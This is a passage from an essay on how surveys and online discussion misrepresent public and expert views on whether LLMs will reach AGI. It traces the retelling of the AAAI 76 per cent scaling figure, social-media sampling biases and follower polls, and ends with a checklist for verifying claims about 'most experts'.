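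Americans' self-rated knowledge of AI has hardly changed, even as use of AI has grown. In March 2026, 45 per cent felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47 per cent eleven months earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

### Expecting slower progress and wanting it

Expecting AI to advance slowly is different from wanting it to. In the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, the median respondent expected AGI in two years, yet 49 per cent of respondents said AI development was too fast, 2.5 per cent said it was too slow, and 63 per cent supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. Many of these people wanted slower progress because they expected it to be fast. The members of the public surveyed by LEAP expect slower progress than experts do, but we can't tell from that forecast whether they would welcome it.

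For *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, Jones and Skiena (2024) asked Americans whether AGI could be built and whether it should be. They defined AGI as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, according to Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* Between 2021 and 2023, people became more convinced that AGI could be built but agreed less strongly that it should be. In a 2023 YouGov poll in Britain, 43 per cent said human-level AI would make society worse, and 26 per cent said it would make society better.

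Surprise at AI's progress does not show whether people expect it to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority found AI's development faster than they had expected. In a March 2023 Public First poll listed by AI Impacts, 42 per cent said the same. These people were comparing the present with their own past guesses, so someone who had expected no progress could say "faster" and still think that LLMs were about to stall. In YouGov's April poll, 38 per cent chose "sceptical" to describe how they felt about advances in AI, which could mean that they doubted the technology, the companies or the benefits.

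### Opinions that the question creates

People often answer questions about things they have never considered. In an experiment in the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although no such law existed. They were probably guessing from the name, and someone who has never heard of AGI might similarly guess from the word "general".

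The format in which people are asked to answer can greatly affect survey results. In a 2023 survey by LEAP's organisers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds of one in some number. Most respondents probably had neither figure in mind before they were asked.

A survey's introduction can also give participants the opinion the survey is meant to measure. One online questionnaire about AGI began by telling participants that some experts saw ChatGPT as a precursor to AGI. Participants who then linked ChatGPT to AGI might only have been repeating what they had just read.

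Reversing a question helps to show which opinions are firm. Anthis and colleagues found that 71 per cent agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", while 37 per cent agreed when "support" was changed to "oppose". The two figures would add up to 100 if everyone had a fixed view, but they add up to about 108. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with any statement, and a share *s* of the rest support regulation. Then *a* + (1 − *a*)*s* = 0.71 and *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) = 0.37, which gives *a* = 0.08 and *s* = 0.68. A large majority therefore still supports slowing down after allowing for people who agree with everything. Support for a six-month pause also changed little with the wording, from 69 per cent when the question gave the arguments for a pause to 66 per cent when it gave the critics' view.

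The public's wish for slower development seems fairly firm, but its estimates of when AGI will arrive shift by decades depending on the wording of the question. An opinion about LLMs as a route to AGI would probably be even less stable, because it depends on two unfamiliar ideas instead of one. A pollster could test this by first asking respondents how a chatbot produces its answers, and by offering "I have no view" as an answer to every question. Half the sample would then see the statement "Making chatbots like ChatGPT larger will eventually produce AI that can do any intellectual task a person can", and the other half would see the same statement with "will never" in place of "will eventually". If 60 per cent agreed with each version, the poll would have measured people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown, not their views on LLMs.

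## How online discussion shapes views of what experts think

Few people who want to know what AI researchers think of LLMs will read a survey report. They are more likely to see a headline, a post or a podcast clip. Many researchers also learn about their colleagues' opinions this way, so the way people discuss AI online affects what researchers believe their colleagues think.

### Where the argument takes place

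Well-known researchers do much of their arguing on X, where LeCun and Hassabis had their dispute about the word "general" in December 2025. Company staff post there about new models on release day. Hacker News, a link-sharing site run by a start-up investor, draws mainly programmers. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum attract people who worry about the risks of AI, some of whom work on AI safety, and their posts are often long and full of numbers. Marcus, Mowshowitz and Raschka write newsletters, and Dwarkesh Patel's podcast gives researchers two hours or more to explain their views.

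Researchers look for each other's opinions online because few other sources have them. They rarely state in their papers whether they expect LLMs to reach AGI. Conferences happen a few times a year, and the people in one's own laboratory are a narrow sample. This may partly explain why NLP researchers misjudged their colleagues' views so badly in 2022.

Reddit is much larger, but most of its users are customers, not researchers, and mostly discuss products. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that predictions about future abilities fell from 5.6 per cent of early posts in the main forum for ChatGPT users to 1.7 per cent of late ones, while frustration with product updates rose from 2.4 to 7.8 per cent. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) studied Reddit posts about AI systems and found that 38 per cent were negative, 20 per cent positive and the rest neutral, with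 shifts around the release of new models. The number of posts also jumps when companies announce models, according to *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025). A wave of complaints on Reddit may therefore mean that an update annoyed people, and is poor evidence that LLMs have stopped improving.

### The 76 per cent figure, retold

AAAI released its report on March 7, 2025, the same day AIhub published *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The AAAI report stated that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Journalists and forum writers then changed almost every part of that statement when they repeated it.

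Some news reports changed which methods researchers were said to doubt. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, refers to language models, although the article itself refers to "existing AI systems". Live Science made the same substitution in its article as well. A newspaper story later reposted on a forum left out scaling and reported that the methods behind today's technology were unlikely to lead to AGI. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can doubt that larger versions of today's systems will be enough and still expect the same methods to work with one addition.

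Headlines also changed the verdict that scaling is "unlikely to be enough". It became "Pouring Billions Into a Dead End" in Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* and "the Wrong Path" in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. Some who doubt that scaling will be enough, such as Hassabis, don't think the companies have taken the wrong path.

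Ten days after the report came out, Ticong (2025) reported in the headline of *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* that 76 per cent of AI researchers considered AGI an "unrealistic goal". The article added "with the existing transformer-based AI technologies", but anyone who read only the headline would miss that qualification. Under that headline, a researcher who expected a new method to lead to AGI by 2035 would count as someone who thought AGI unrealistic. The University College London survey suggests that there are many such researchers.

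Live Science's headline called the 475 people who answered the AAAI survey "scientists" who "agree", and TechSpot's *chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* called them "most AI experts". Gizmodo's "panel of hundreds" merged them with the 24 researchers who wrote the report. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quoted LeCun's doubts about LLMs and then wrote that his view "appears backed by a majority of academics in the field". Readers would naturally have assumed that the survey had asked about LLMs. TechSpot also reported "growing skepticism", but a single survey can't show change over time.

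Press coverage also attributed one person's reasons to the survey's respondents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to organise the report, told *New Scientist* that the vast investments in scaling had "always seemed to me to be misplaced". Landymore and TechSpot both reprinted the remark. Russell then told Live Science that current networks are an inefficient way to represent concepts, and Live Science introduced this technical explanation as what "the survey experts say". Someone who read all three articles might think they had seen three independent reports of doubt, when all three relied on the same survey and Russell's interpretation of it.

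Henry Kautz, who chaired the report's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most people, including most AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags "about a year or two behind the technology". His comment appeared near the end of the article about the wrong path, though a headline based on it would have been just as accurate.

By October 2025, people on the EA Forum were treating the figure as general knowledge. One post said that around three quarters of "AI experts" don't think scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI, in a sentence that gave no date or sample and didn't mention AAAI. Elsewhere on the forum, a writer quoted the original wording and acknowledged, "I frequently shorthand this to a belief that LLMs won't scale to AGI". The writer added that the question was broader and gave the page number. The shorthand is logically defensible, but readers who see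 only the shorthand can't work out the original wording from it.

Some readers corrected the story. When someone posted Landymore's article on a small discussion site, one commenter quoted the survey result and objected that the researchers were "not saying the entire industry is a dead end". Another agreed that the headline went further than the survey but thought it was fair, because companies had promised AGI soon and larger models would not deliver it in time. That criticism of the companies is reasonable, but AAAI didn't mention their promises or set a deadline in its question.

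Reporting the finding accurately doesn't take more space. On LessWrong, Teun van der Weij summarized it in one sentence about as long as Ticong's headline, keeping the phrase "scaling current approaches" and both of the survey's terms for improbability. He then gave the number of respondents and the shares from universities and companies.

### Who writes the posts

Uchiba and Miyazaki (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon*, studied who posts about AI in mathematics on Mastodon, a social network made up of many independent servers. They listed 1,002 accounts whose owners described themselves as mathematical researchers or students. Because they chose the accounts without considering how often the owners posted or what they thought of AI, the study is unusually good evidence of how many people in a research community stay silent. They found no public posts from 730 of the accounts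 between January and September 2026. All 1,191 posts about AI in mathematics came from 101 accounts, so readers heard about the subject from about one in ten of these mathematicians.

A change in who posts can look like a change of opinion. Between July and September, the share of an average contributor's AI posts that raised social or institutional concerns, such as the influence of companies, rose from 22.4 to 45.8 per cent. The rise is weak evidence that mathematicians were becoming more worried, because only 19 accounts posted about AI in both months, while 40 did so only in September and 12 only in July. Uchiba and Miyazaki calculate that the new contributors added 33.1 percentage points to the share, while other shifts in the mix of contributors took away 14. Changes in what the 19 regulars wrote about added 4.3 points.

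An AI model classified the posts. When Uchiba and Miyazaki repeated the classification on a sample, two runs gave a post identical labels less than half the time, but they agreed about 90 per cent of the time on whether a post concerned AI and mathematics. The count of contributors is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by topic.

A simple example shows how much posting frequency matters. Suppose that 10 researchers in a field of 100 believe LLMs are a dead end, and each of them posts nine times a week. The other 90 disagree and post once a week each. The 10 write 90 posts and so do the 90, so half of all posts express a view that one researcher in ten holds. In general, if a share *p* of the field holds a view and posts *k* times as often as everyone else, the view's share of the posts is

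*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 9, the view's share of posts is 0.9/1.8, or one half. A count of posts therefore reveals little about how many people in the field hold a view. When half the posts express it, its holders could be 10 per cent of the field if they post nine times as often as the rest, 50 per cent if they post equally often, or 90 per cent if they post a ninth as often.

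Social media researchers face this problem when they choose accounts to study. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020) compares two ways of sampling people who discussed the 2018 American midterm elections. Picking accounts at random gives each one the same chance of being chosen. Picking tweets at random and studying the accounts that posted them gives each account a chance in proportion to how much it tweets, and the accounts sampled this way were hyperactive. People who scroll through a feed are also sampling posts. In the example of the 100 researchers, 50 per cent of the posts come from people who think LLMs are a dead end, although only 10 per cent of the researchers hold that view.

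A minority can also post less than the majority. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, privately surveyed members of online communities and compared their opinions with what people posted there. Of those who believed they were in the minority, 72.1 per cent stayed silent, and they were half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority. If 40 researchers in 100 held a view, believed they were in the minority and so posted half as often, they would write 20 posts for every 60 from the others, and their view would appear in 25 per cent of posts instead of 40. A newcomer who shared the view would then feel more outnumbered than the first 40 did, and would have more reason to keep quiet.

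Zhao and colleagues studied political and social opinions, where the pressure to conform may be stronger than in a technical dispute. But a researcher who contradicts an employer's public position risks more than online criticism. It is unclear whether prolific posting or silence affects discussion of LLMs more, and therefore whether feeds exaggerate doubt or confidence.

### Which posts people see

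Attention is even less evenly distributed than posting. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) reports that the top 1 per cent of users (81 of 8,148 accounts) received 61.5 per cent of all engagement during one week of that discussion in March 2026. News organisations take part in the Hezbollah discussion, so the exact share may not carry over to AI. But attention could be similarly concentrated among researchers, because a few have hundreds of thousands of followers and most have hardly any.

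A rare opinion can look common online if accounts with many followers hold it, because those accounts appear in many people's feeds. This is called a "majority illusion". *Friends as Sensors* (2026) finds that the accounts people follow reach an audience about 175 times larger, on average, than random accounts do. Suppose that each of 100 researchers follows ten others, including the same five famous ones. If only those five think LLMs will reach AGI, half of the people in almost every feed hold that view, although only 5 per cent of the field does.

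Exaggerated wording probably helps posts spread. In *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?*, Yu, Chen and Wang (2026) looked for framing that makes news sound more historic, urgent or catastrophic than the facts justify. They collected 13,060 posts on ten subjects, including AI, from 330 influential accounts on six platforms in July 2026. They scored each account by averaging how often its posts showed each of five kinds of exaggeration. The average score was 7.74 on X, 3.30 on YouTube and 0.78 for newsletters and similar feeds.

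The high score for X came largely from the replies. When Yu and colleagues separated each tweet from its five top replies, the replies scored 3.5 times as high as the tweets, or 1.5 times as high for equal lengths of text. The tweets alone scored about the same as posts on YouTube and Bluesky. A researcher's post about a new model may therefore be fairly restrained, while people replying to it claim that AGI has arrived or that the whole industry is a fraud. The method caught only about 38 per cent of the emotionally loaded posts that human readers identified.

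Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which emotional and moral language made posts spread further. In their own engagement data, from the Chinese platform Weibo, exaggerated posts got modestly more engagement than other posts from the same accounts. This comparison rules out the explanation that popular people simply exaggerate more. Even a small advantage matters when it adds to differences in how often people post. If each post by the 10 prolific researchers who believe LLMs are a dead end also reached twice as many people as a post by one of the other 90, their view would make up two thirds of what readers saw.

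An early study, *Tweeting AI* (2017), found that experts' tweets about AI were more negative than other users' and spread further, and that academics were less positive than students and people in industry. Most of the experts' tweets were about technical work and conference news. The study predates ChatGPT by five years and doesn't compare experts who tweet with experts who don't, so it can't show whether today's most visible researchers are more sceptical than the field as a whole.

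Readers can also easily mistake what a negative post is about. Uchiba and Miyazaki found 38 mathematicians' accounts that had judged both the technical quality of AI work and the way people presented, credited or checked it. On average, the share of negative judgements was 19.4 percentage points higher for presentation, credit and checking than for technical quality. A mathematician who thinks a model's proof is excellent may still post that the company's announcement of it was disgraceful, and it would be wrong to count that post as a vote against LLMs.

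### Old statements that return as new

In June 2024, Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had delayed AGI by "probably like five to 10 years", as Benzinga quoted him that month. On October 3, 2026, Afifi-Sabet's article used the remark as a "Quote of the day" in its headline, without the date or the word "probably". Anyone who read only the headline in the month after GPT-6 Astra's release could have taken the quote as Chollet's response to the latest models.

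The headline also left out what Chollet had said since. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on Chollet's own test, he wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3", a statement Willison preserved on his weblog. Chollet wasn't withdrawing his complaint about OpenAI's effect on other research, which is compatible with being impressed by o3. But a reader who wants to know what he thinks of LLMs needs both statements and their dates.

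*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) combined several old statements nine days after the quotation reappeared. The researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median estimate from 2027 to 2034 in January, nine months before the headline. By November his forecasts had moved earlier again. The article gave the dates of Kokotajlo's revision, Chollet's remark and the AAAI survey, which many retellings omit, but its search-engine description combined them as "Experts agree LLMs lack key reasoning". The article also still placed Chollet at Google, which he had left.

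The mood online can change with hardly any new information. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about ten years away, and many people online took this as a sign that the field had become more pessimistic. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Andrej Karpathy* points out that this shift came "when objectively nothing has happened". Others had already given similar dates, but had described ten years as soon rather than far off.

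### Polls of followers

Anyone on X can poll their followers, and a poll can get thousands of answers within a day. The respondents are people who follow one account, saw the post and chose to vote, even though the result looks like a survey. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) examines about 13,000 such polls on the 2020 American presidential election. The polls collected about 20 million votes, around 1,500 each, but over-represented some groups of people. The site also showed the public different vote counts from those it showed the users who posted the polls.

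More votes don't make an online poll representative if the voters are mostly the poster's followers. With 5,000 votes split evenly, the usual formula gives a sampling margin of only 1.4 points, but it assumes a random sample. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers is evenly divided on whether LLMs will lead to AGI. A well-known sceptic is followed by 300 of the doubters and 100 of the believers, and a well-known optimist by 100 of the doubters and 300 of the believers. If each posts a poll and all these followers vote, 75 per cent of voters will doubt LLMs in the sceptic's poll and 25 per cent in the optimist's. Both could honestly report their results as what "AI researchers" think. In practice, most voters wouldn't be researchers, and neither poster could tell which ones were.

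Follower polls can still be useful alongside a proper survey. *Election Polls on Social Media* suggests they might reach people who refuse to answer conventional pollsters. Staff at AI companies could be such a group, since many would ignore a questionnaire from a scientific society but might vote in a colleague's poll.

### What informal discussion does well

Forum readers found a mistake in LEAP's first report, which had presented a predicted share of votes as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute had missed it in its own checks before publication, and corrected it within weeks. Anyone who disagrees with a forum post can reply directly underneath, while a reader who finds a mistake in a printed report has to contact the publisher and may not get an answer.

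Online discussion also makes people give reasons. In August 2025, less than two weeks after GPT-5 came out, ryan_greenblatt explained on LessWrong how the year's results had changed his forecast. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the long run. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate. Readers could check each figure and argue with the conclusion, whereas a questionnaire answer of "unlikely" includes no reasoning to check.

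Online discussion also responds quickly to events. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026. Uchiba and Miyazaki found that 13 accounts posted about AI and mathematics in the week before the release, and 28 in the week that began that day. An advisory group of mathematicians issued a statement on the same day, so the release may not account for the whole increase. Some mathematicians complained that OpenAI had publicised the number of results while disclosing little about its prompts or how it chose the problems. Others defended the results as valuable even where they built on existing knowledge. The University College London survey, by comparison, came out 20 months after its last respondent had answered, and several generations of models had appeared in between.

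Online posts are a good source of arguments and early reactions, because a reader can judge an argument without knowing how many researchers accept it. But the number of posts, likes or famous names supporting a view does not show how common that view is among researchers.

### How to trace a claim about "most experts"

A reader who sees that most experts believe something can usually check it in a few minutes.

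1. *Find the source.* Follow the links back to the people who asked the question, and don't stop at an article about them. Several articles may depend on one survey and one interview.
2. *Read the wording.* Compare the original question and answers with the claim. For the 76 per cent figure, check whether "scaling up", "current AI approaches" and "unlikely" have all survived.
3. *Look at the sample.* Find out who could answer and how the organisers reached them. A poll of one person's followers and a list of signatures both fail here.
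4. *Check the date.* Use the date when people answered, not the date of the article. AAAI's respondents had answered by March 2025, so an article from October 2026 can't use them as evidence of what researchers think of GPT-6 Astra.
5. *Find the number who answered that question.* It may be much smaller than the total. Fewer than a third of the participants in the survey by AAAI (2025) answered its questions on robots, for example.

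If the links lead only to a post without a source, the claim is evidence of little more than what its author believes. If they lead to AAAI's report, an accurate version would be: "In a survey published in March 2025, 76 per cent of the AI researchers and students who answered thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI."
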